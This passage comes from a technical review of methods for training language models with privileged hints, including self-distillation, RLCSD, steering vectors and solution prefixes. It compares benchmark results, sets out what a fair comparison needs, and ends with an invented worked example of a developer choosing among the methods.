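Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested this explanation and found it incomplete. They used models that can either think at length or answer directly, and compared training on each kind of answer. With direct answers of up to 1,024 tokens, OPSD improved the model's later performance in thinking mode. With long thinking answers, it made that performance worse than before training. This happened with all three kinds of context they tested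 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and with the one they tested in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another family.

The teacher lowered the average probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check" in both kinds of answer, so this alone can't explain why one kind of training helped and the other hurt. Weakening the loss on those words also barely changed how often the student used them.

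Another measurement fits the results better. Relative to the student, a teacher that saw a full reasoning trace raised the probability of correct direct answers more than that of incorrect ones. For long thinking answers, the order was reversed, so the training signal tended to favor incorrect answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the thinking answers were also longer and the loss covered a different share of each answer.

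### What the solution adds to self-distillation

A gain from OPSD doesn't show that the privileged context was useful. To separate the context's effect from the overall gain, Zhang and colleagues trained some students with a teacher that didn't see the context. The teacher was in thinking mode while the student answered directly, so they still assigned different probabilities and the student could learn from the teacher.

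The researchers prepared six kinds of context for each of 5,319 mathematics problems. All six gave the same correct answer, but they differed in how much reasoning they included. The table shows how much each improved the Qwen model's accuracy in thinking mode on 384 test problems after 100 training steps:

| Context in the teacher's prompt | Average length (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
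| None | 0 | 1.80 |
| Answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central idea | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

More than half of the best gain occurred without any context, and an answer to the wrong problem gave nearly as much. The polished solution added 1.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this result is not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of context. The full trace was over nine times as long as the polished solution but gave a smaller gain.

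SmolLM3 benefited more clearly from the context. After 50 steps, students whose teacher saw the full trace scored 2.0 points higher than those whose teacher saw none of it. By step 100, all the SmolLM3 students scored below the starting model, although those trained with the full trace had fallen least.

The Qwen model's gains were largest on problems that it had failed in all four direct attempts but already solved 62% of the time when it could think at length. Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-distillation mainly gives the model better access to abilities it already has, since it uses the same parameters whether it answers directly or thinks at length. This is useful, but hints were originally meant to teach a model to solve problems that it can't yet solve at all.

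The ranking also depends on the answer mode and answer length. When the Qwen students had to answer directly, those trained without any context beat those trained with the full trace by 10.8 points. The first group also wrote longer answers, and when the researchers graded only about the first 4,000 tokens of each answer, the group trained with the full trace scored higher. Developers should therefore test in the mode and at the answer length that users will get.

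### Subtracting the effect of a wrong hint

Pan and colleagues' method, RLCSD, tries to remove style drift by giving the teacher two kinds of hint. One contains a correct solution and the other an incorrect solution from the student's own failed rollouts. Both use exactly the same wording and present the solution as correct. If reading any solution makes the teacher more confident, the change in style should appear with both hints, and subtracting one from the other should remove it:

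contrast = log(probability with a correct hint) − log(average probability with wrong hints)

Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.20, and the teacher gives it 0.05 with either hint. Ordinary self-distillation discourages the word, because its log-probability is 1.39 lower for the teacher than for the student. The contrast between the two hints is zero, so RLCSD leaves the word alone. Now suppose the teacher gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.9 with the correct hint and 0.1 with the wrong one. The contrast is 2.20, so RLCSD strongly supports the digit.

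Wrong solutions can contain very different errors, so RLCSD averages the probabilities over four of them. It also never uses an answer as a hint when scoring that same answer, because the teacher would then give every token a probability close to 1.

RLCSD keeps the GRPO advantage and uses the contrast to adjust it. The program converts the contrast c into an adjustment of 0.5 × tanh(c / 1.3), which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and ignores very small adjustments. For the digit 7, the adjustment is 0.47. In a successful answer with an advantage of +0.58, that token's advantage rises to +1.05. In a failed answer with an advantage of −0.58, it rises to −0.11, so the update penalizes the digit much less than the rest of the answer. Another rule prevents an adjustment from changing the sign of an advantage.

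The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks and on logic puzzles of four levels of difficulty, all without hints:

| Model and task | Untrained | GRPO | OPSD | SDPO | RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 51.9 | 55.1 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 75.5 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.6 | 78.6 | 77.3 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
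| Olmo-3-7B, mathematics | 77.3 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic | 47.6 | 53.1 | 50.3 | 52.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 60.1 | 63.1 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 59.6 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B, logic | 56.2 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 61.6 | 66.1 |

In Pan and colleagues' results, RLCSD had the highest average in every row, and its answer lengths stayed stable in mathematics. It led GRPO by 3.3 to 7.4 points on logic puzzles but by only 0.1 to 1.4 points on mathematics, where a few problems could account for the difference.

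The wrong hints seem to matter. Removing them from RLCSD and keeping only the correct one lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 78.4 to 74.8 on mathematics and from 68.2 to 61.5 on logic, both below ordinary GRPO. Adding wrong hints to OPSD raised its averages by about one point. Using the contrast alone, without the GRPO advantage, also gave worse results than GRPO, so even the corrected signal is not a good substitute for checking the answer.

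RLCSD doesn't help when every rollout in a group fails. It discards any group without both a success and a failure, even when the dataset supplies a correct solution. The hints help decide which tokens deserve credit on problems the model sometimes solves, but they don't help it reach its first success on harder ones.

### Storing the general effect of hints in a steering vector

Le and colleagues' method, ASH, stores part of the hints' effect in the steering vector that recovered about half of the context gap, rather than distilling the hints into all of the model's parameters. At each training step, the program trains the vector on the model's four guided and four plain answers, making the guided answers more probable and the plain answers less probable given the plain prompt.

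Let P be the model's probability for an answer from the plain prompt, and P_v the same probability with the vector switched on. For a guided answer y⁺ and a plain answer y⁻, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β [log(P_v(y⁺) / P(y⁺)) − log(P_v(y⁻) / P(y⁻))])

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. A vector of zeros changes nothing and gives a loss of 0.693. If the vector raises the log-probability of the guided answer by 5 and lowers that of the plain answer by 5, the loss falls to 0.313. The formula comes from Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

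In this step, the program changes only the vector. It then updates the model with GRPO on the same eight answers. It repeats both steps throughout training so that the vector still fits the model as the model changes. When running the trained model, the developer adds the final vector at the middle layer for every token.

The vector provided most of the improvement. The table gives average pass@8 on four sets of competition mathematics, with HiLL, the trained hint writer, for comparison:

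| Model | GRPO | HiLL | ASH, vector off | ASH, vector on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.66 | 37.53 | 35.72 | 39.50 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.54 | 53.58 | 51.28 | 55.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.97 | 20.77 | 18.93 | 22.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.29 | 33.04 | 30.53 | 35.19 |

With the vector off, all four models scored above GRPO but below HiLL. Switching it on added 3.7 to 4.7 points and put them ahead of both. The vector, trained only on mathematics, also raised pass@8 by 3.7 to 9.1 points on a test of logical reasoning and by 1.5 to 3.0 points on a programming test. ASH took about 1.5 times as long to train as GRPO, and HiLL took twice as long.

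These gains across subjects support the idea that the vector stores a general way of working. But the experiments don't show that this way of working has to come from hints. Le and colleagues didn't test a vector trained to favor correct plain answers over incorrect ones, which might have had a similar effect. Their loss ignores correctness, so the vector also learns from guided answers that are wrong.

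Le and colleagues also prove that the remaining gap between guided success and plain success with the vector on is at most √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions of whole answers. Success rates can't differ by more than 1, so this limit is useful only when D is below 0.5. D can easily exceed 0.5 for long answers, and the loss reduces it only indirectly.

A single vector also has limited capacity because it applies the same change to every question. One problem asks for the smallest number base in which the digits 777 represent a fourth power. With the vector on, the 4-billion-parameter model found the correct base, 18, but answered with the fourth power itself, 2401. The smaller model looked for a square instead of a fourth power. Le and colleagues suspect that the vector pulled both models slightly away from the question, and suggest separate vectors for different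 tasks or questions. They present this as a single case, so it's unclear how often the vector causes such errors.

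## Comparing the methods and choosing among them

There are about a dozen ways to train a model with help it won't have later, including steering vectors, and few developers can try more than two or three. The table lists the main ones. The compute figures are relative to ordinary GRPO and come from different papers, models and hardware, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | What the plain prompt trains on | What the context must contain | Extra cost | Main way it fails |
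|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided prompts only (QuestA) | Nothing | Enough of a solution to produce some successes | 1.2 times the training time | The skill works only with the hint |
| Guided and plain prompts (POPE, PrefixRL) | The model's own plain rollouts | Part of a correct solution | A search for prefixes before training | A shortcut can still pay off on hard problems |
| Keywords with dropout (NudgeRL) | Plain rollouts, plus answers written with keywords | The name of a plausible method | 44% more compute for the same number of rollouts | A fixed set of keywords may stop adding variety |
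| Hints after failure (SAGE) | Plain rollouts, on problems where at least one succeeds | An outline of a reference solution | 1.8 to 2.3 times the training time | The hardest problems get almost no plain training |
| Trained hint writer (HiLL) | Plain rollouts, on problems where at least one succeeds | A reference solution for the hint writer | 2 to 3.8 times the training time | Hints can leak the answer |
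| Off-Context GRPO | Plain rollouts, plus guided answers with an importance weight | A short prefix or hint | A search for prefixes, and twice as many prompts | Long hints make the weights unreliable |
| Distilling guided answers (π-Distill) | Answers from the model with the context | Information the model can already use or learn to use | Scoring each answer under both prompts | The student copies choices it has no basis for |
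| Self-distillation (OPSD) | The model's own plain answers, scored by a copy with the context | A solution or feedback | Steps take 1.8 times as long, but the run needs fewer | Reasoning becomes shorter and less careful |
| Steering vector (ASH) | The model's own plain rollouts | Half of a reference solution | 1.5 times the training time | One vector has to suit every question |

Developers can often choose a method by the context it needs, listed in the context column, before they compare accuracy. A developer with no written solutions can use the methods that rely on keywords, the model's own rare successes or feedback from running code. The other methods need a written solution to every training problem that requires a hint.

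### Five methods with the same solution prefixes

Agrawal and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their 595 hard MATH problems, with three random seeds per method. They tested the models without hints on AIME problems from 1983 to 2026, questions from the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam (Gaokao), and a set of olympiad problems called OmniMath. The comparison includes BREAD, which chooses prefixes during training and optimizes the guided objective. They repeated the experiment on smaller models with one seed per method.

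| Method | 7B: pass@1 | 7B: pass@16 | 7B: pass@1 on training problems | 3B: pass@1 | 1.5B: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.8 | 49.0 | 0.7 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 27.8 | 49.6 | 1.0 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 50.3 | 4.0 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 50.7 | 5.7 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 51.4 | 6.8 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Off-Context GRPO, adaptive | 30.8 | 51.0 | 2.5 | 24.4 | 18.9 |
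| Off-Context GRPO, fixed | 31.7 | 51.4 | 6.2 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

With the 7B model, the fixed version of Off-Context GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by 3.9 points and POPE by 1.4. About two thirds of each lead comes from the Gaokao questions, where scores also varied most between seeds. Judging by that variation, the lead over ordinary GRPO is at least 3.5 standard errors, while the lead over POPE is between 1.6 and 2.2. With three runs per method, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Off-Context GRPO beats training without hints, but not that its importance weight beats POPE's simpler mix of guided and plain prompts.

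The evaluation also adds some uncertainty. The paper reports a Gaokao score of 44.2% for the untrained model, but 42.0% for the same model in a separate experiment with written hints, although pass@16 is identical in both places. It doesn't explain this 2.2-point difference, which is nearly as large as the 2.7-point gap between Off-Context GRPO and POPE on that benchmark.

Pass@16 barely changed, with a best average of 51.4% compared with 49.6% for ordinary GRPO. On OmniMath, every method with hints scored slightly below ordinary GRPO. The models became more reliable on problems they could already solve in 16 attempts, but they solved few new ones. On the training problems, however, hints helped the model solve more problems. Its pass@16 was 14.8% (about 88 problems) with Off-Context GRPO, compared with 7.0% (about 42) with ordinary GRPO.

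The 3B results make the source of the benchmark gains harder to identify. The fixed version had the best benchmark score but solved only 1.3% of its hard training problems in one attempt, compared with 1.0% for ordinary GRPO and 6.1% for POPE. Its higher benchmark score therefore did not come mainly from a new ability to solve the problems that needed hints.

At the two smaller sizes, PrefixRL and BREAD scored below ordinary GRPO, while POPE stayed 0.5 and 0.3 points above it. The comparison used one seed, and differences this small could easily reverse with another.

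Agrawal and colleagues also reimplemented the rival methods with the same model, prefixes and settings. This removes many accidental differences, but it also changes the methods. PrefixRL normally uses the model's own successful rollouts, but here it continued from reference solutions, so its low score is weak evidence of how well the original method works.

All runs made four passes through the data, but they weren't matched on tokens. The fixed methods had two prompts per problem and sampled about 76,000 rollouts, while ordinary GRPO had one prompt per problem and sampled about 38,000. More rollouts might not have helped ordinary GRPO much, since nearly all of its groups failed. The comparison between the fixed version and POPE is fairer, because both trained on the same prompts.

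### Keywords against solution prefixes

Lee and colleagues compared NudgeRL's keywords with prefixes from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They followed POPE's prompt format and its mix of guided and plain prompts. POPE's procedure for choosing a prefix length for each problem was not publicly available, so they trained five models, each with one fixed length for every problem. All the scores are for single attempts without hints:

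| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.444 | 0.367 | 0.406 |
| 5% of the solution | 0.404 | 0.342 | 0.373 |
| 10% of the solution | 0.405 | 0.369 | 0.387 |
| 15% of the solution | 0.460 | 0.337 | 0.399 |
| 20% of the solution | 0.439 | 0.364 | 0.401 |
| 25% of the solution | 0.430 | 0.368 | 0.399 |
| NudgeRL | 0.482 | 0.393 | 0.438 |
| NudgeRL without its extra loss | 0.423 | 0.362 | 0.393 |

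Even with the best prefix length for each year's exam, the prefix method averages only 0.415, below NudgeRL's 0.438. Lee and colleagues conclude that varied suggestions help more than part of a correct solution does.

The last row, which comes from another of their experiments, weakens that conclusion. Without its extra loss, NudgeRL scored slightly below the best prefix length. The prefix runs had no comparable loss, so it could account for NudgeRL's whole lead. A fair test would add the loss to the prefix runs too.

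The training problems also put prefixes at a disadvantage. POPE gives prefixes only for problems that the model keeps failing, while Lee and colleagues used a general collection in which many problems need no help. The scores are noisy too. Lengthening the prefix from 10% to 15% of the solution raised the 2024 score by 0.055 and lowered the 2025 score by 0.032, which is hard to explain except by chance.

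### Comparing hints with the same number of answers

Le and colleagues compared several kinds of hint, using eight answers per question throughout. On competition mathematics, three existing methods ranked in the same order on all four models tested. SAGE, which uses graded outlines, beat QuestA, which always reveals half the solution, by 1.5 to 1.8 points of pass@8. HiLL, whose hint writer learns to avoid revealing too much, beat SAGE by another 1.0 to 1.9 points. The consistent ranking supports using hints that reveal less and adapt to the model, although the methods also differ in other ways.

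The ranking also follows training time. QuestA was the quickest of the three and HiLL the slowest. A developer could have trained ordinary GRPO for twice as long instead of using HiLL. Rewards levelled off in the last third of training, so the extra time might have helped little, but no run tested this. The paper reports no repeated training runs and doesn't test importance weights or distillation.

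### Distillation against the other approaches

Comparisons between distillation and ordinary reinforcement learning have produced conflicting results. Robert and Qader cite a score of 48.8% for SDPO on a programming benchmark where GRPO scored 41.2%. In Pan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, SDPO scored below GRPO with all four models. The results may differ because error messages from running code are more useful to a teacher than a finished solution.

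Robert and Qader also describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy, who gave the teacher a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. Averaged over 12 attempts, this beat self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11. A separate critic model wrote the critiques, while GRPO received only a score of 0 or 1, so the large lead over GRPO reflects better information as well as a different training method.

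Penaloza and colleagues came closest to comparing correction with distillation, but their π-Distill method combines an importance weight with a distillation penalty. They also didn't test random omission, so their experiment doesn't show how the three approaches rank in their usual forms.

Two recent papers discuss the choice between distillation and reinforcement learning, but neither settles it. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) treats the two as different uses of the same guided model. For agents that act over many steps, it proposes letting the guided model write the rollouts and then applying an ordinary reward. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), Kaur and colleagues leave out reinforcement learning and study how distillation affects individual tokens. They suggest that hybrid methods, such as those that use self-distillation only in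 certain cases or only to adjust the size of each update, may reduce the harm they found.

As of early October 2026, no known study compares omission, correction and distillation under the same compute budget. One may exist, since Robert and Qader count more than two hundred papers on self-distillation and related work. Without one, any ranking of the three methods has to combine results from different models, hints and tasks.

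### What a fair comparison needs

Every method in a comparison should start from the same model and tasks and use the same number of tokens, including those used to write hints, search for prefixes and select problems. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, finding the 595 hard problems took 64 attempts at each of 5,586 problems, or about 357,000 rollouts, more than four times as many as in the longest fixed-prefix training run. All their methods used the same selected problems, so the selection doesn't bias the comparison, but a developer who copies the procedure will also need compute for this step.

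Using the same number of tokens doesn't guarantee equal compute, as NudgeRL and self-distillation both show. A comparison should report both tokens and compute, preferably with a curve of accuracy against compute, because one method may lead early in training and another later.

Each method needs to be run with several seeds because the differences between methods are small. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point, and one method is truly 1.4 points better than another, detecting the difference four times out of five takes about nine runs of each. Few of the studies on hints used more than three runs per method.

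The main score has to come from plain prompts on new problems, at the answer length that users will get. Robert and Qader warn that AIME 2024 problems appear in some models' training data, so a comparison should include a benchmark published after the model. They also recommend repeating the experiment outside the Qwen family, because even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, which doesn't happen with Llama or OLMo. A comparison should also report pass@k alongside the single-attempt score. In one experiment that Robert and Qader cite, self-distillation raised pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% while pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

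The control without hints needs as much tuning as the other methods. In Lee and colleagues' runs with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, ordinary GRPO averaged 0.281 with 32 rollouts per problem but collapsed to 0.160 with 64, below the untrained model's 0.225. Almost any alternative would have looked good against a control run only with 64 rollouts.

A second control should use irrelevant hints, to separate the effect of the hint's content from the effect of changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran such a control for self-distillation and found that an answer to a different problem gave most of the benefit. Lee and colleagues didn't train with keywords unrelated to the problem, so it's possible that almost any suggestion would have led the model to vary its methods.

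A comparison of omission, correction and distillation should test each method with at least two kinds of hint. For example, an importance weight may help when the hint is a solution prefix but make little difference when it is a keyword. If the comparison uses only one kind of hint, a method could perform best just because it suits that hint.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer wants an 8-billion-parameter model to solve physics problems with numerical answers. The developer has 2,000 training problems with worked solutions, 400 validation problems and 600 test problems. The model will write out its reasoning, and users will supply only the question. The results in this example are invented.

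The developer first measures the plain success rate, s0, with 16 attempts at each training problem. The average is 24%, but the model fails all 16 attempts on 700 problems. After another 48 attempts at each of those, 500 are still unsolved. This takes 65,600 rollouts, about half as many as making 64 attempts at every problem. There is good evidence for looking at problems separately, because the 24% average doesn't show which groups contain no successes.

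A problem may not need a hint even if a model fails it in 64 out of 64 attempts. The true success rate could be as high as 4.6%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, and at that rate 31% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Ordinary training also achieved much more on such problems in Qu and colleagues' study than in Agrawal and colleagues', which used a different model and settings.

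The developer therefore trains without hints for 300 steps. Success on the 500 hard problems rises from 0.4% to 1.1%, so these problems do need hints. If it had reached 10%, the developer could have continued without hints. The 10% cutoff follows from the arithmetic of groups of eight, but the choice to decide at 300 steps is a judgement. The developer reuses this run as the start of the control.

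Next, the developer looks for the weakest hint that is sufficient. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a suitable measurement, in which the same model attempts each task with and without the hint, and the difference between its scores is the hint's usefulness. That study used four attempts per task in each condition. Four are enough to compare kinds of hint over many tasks, but too few to choose a hint for each one. A hint that gives an 11% success rate would produce no success in four attempts 63% of the time. The developer makes 16 attempts at each of 100 hard problems:

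| Hint | Success rate | Problems with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 6 |
| Keyword | 1.2% | 13 |
| Outline without results | 11% | 58 |
| First 20% of the solution | 14% | 61 |
| First 40% of the solution | 31% | 82 |

The keyword makes too few problems trainable. The outline makes more than half of the problems trainable without revealing any intermediate results, so the developer chooses it over the two prefixes. The requirement that at least half become trainable is a judgement. Moderate evidence supports preferring weak hints, including the ranking in Le and colleagues' study and the benefit of penalizing reliance in HiLL. However, Agrawal and colleagues got better benchmark scores from short prefixes than from written hints when they fixed both before training.

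The developer must then choose between omission, correction and distillation. Distillation is a poor fit for outlines, because an outline is different for every problem and the model can't store it for later use as it could a manual. Distillation has also reduced the performance of models that reason at length, by up to 17% in relative terms in the work that Robert and Qader cite. Agrawal and colleagues object to self-distillation on very hard problems because the student's own answers are nearly all wrong. The teacher therefore mostly scores failed attempts, while guided rollouts include successes.

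These reasons favor omission. On the 500 hard problems, the program removes the whole outline from half of the rollouts, leaving the plain prompt. The other 1,500 problems have no hints. Evidence from NudgeRL and Le and colleagues' joint training supports mixing the two kinds of prompt, but the omission rate of 0.5 is only a convenient starting point.

A second version adds NudgeRL's extra loss with a coefficient of 0.1. The developer leaves out the importance weight because the model writes a complete answer from an outline. Experiments support adding the loss, but the decision to leave out the weight for this kind of hint is based on judgement.

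The choice would be different with other kinds of context. If the context were a software manual that applied to every task, distillation would be the first method to try, given Alakuijala and colleagues' results. If the developer had no solutions, the easiest options to try would be keywords and prefixes from the model's own rare successes.

Before starting the two hinted runs, the developer writes down when to stop them. Every 50 steps, the model makes eight attempts at each validation problem from the plain prompt. At a success rate near 30%, the randomness of the attempts gives a score a standard error of at most 0.8 points, and the difference between two runs one of at most about 1.1. The developer sets these rules:

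1. Stop a run if its updates grow to five times their early size and stay there for 20 steps.
2. At 600 steps, stop a run if its plain validation score is no higher than the control's was after the same number of tokens.
3. Otherwise, continue until the plain score has gone four checks without a new best.

Some evidence supports the first rule, because updates grew before the reward collapsed in Agrawal and colleagues' run without the weight. The numbers in all three rules are judgements. Waiting until step 600 allows for slow carry-over, which took up to 800 steps in Setlur and colleagues' test with very long prefixes. Outlines combined with plain prompts should work sooner. A rising guided score does not justify extending a run that fails the second rule.

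Suppose the run with the extra loss has the best validation score. The developer trains it and the control with two more seeds each, then scores all six models once on the test problems. The hinted models solve 48.2%, 49.5% and 49.3% in one attempt, and the controls solve 45.4%, 46.9% and 46.0%. The hinted models lead by 2.9 points on average, and each of them beats every control. If the developer had decided beforehand that a two-point gain would justify the work of writing outlines, the hinted model is the better choice.

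The developer also compares pass@8. If it is lower for the hinted models, they have become more accurate on a single attempt but solve fewer problems when given eight. That may be acceptable if users see only one answer, but the control could be the better model for a service that samples eight answers and checks each against a simulation.
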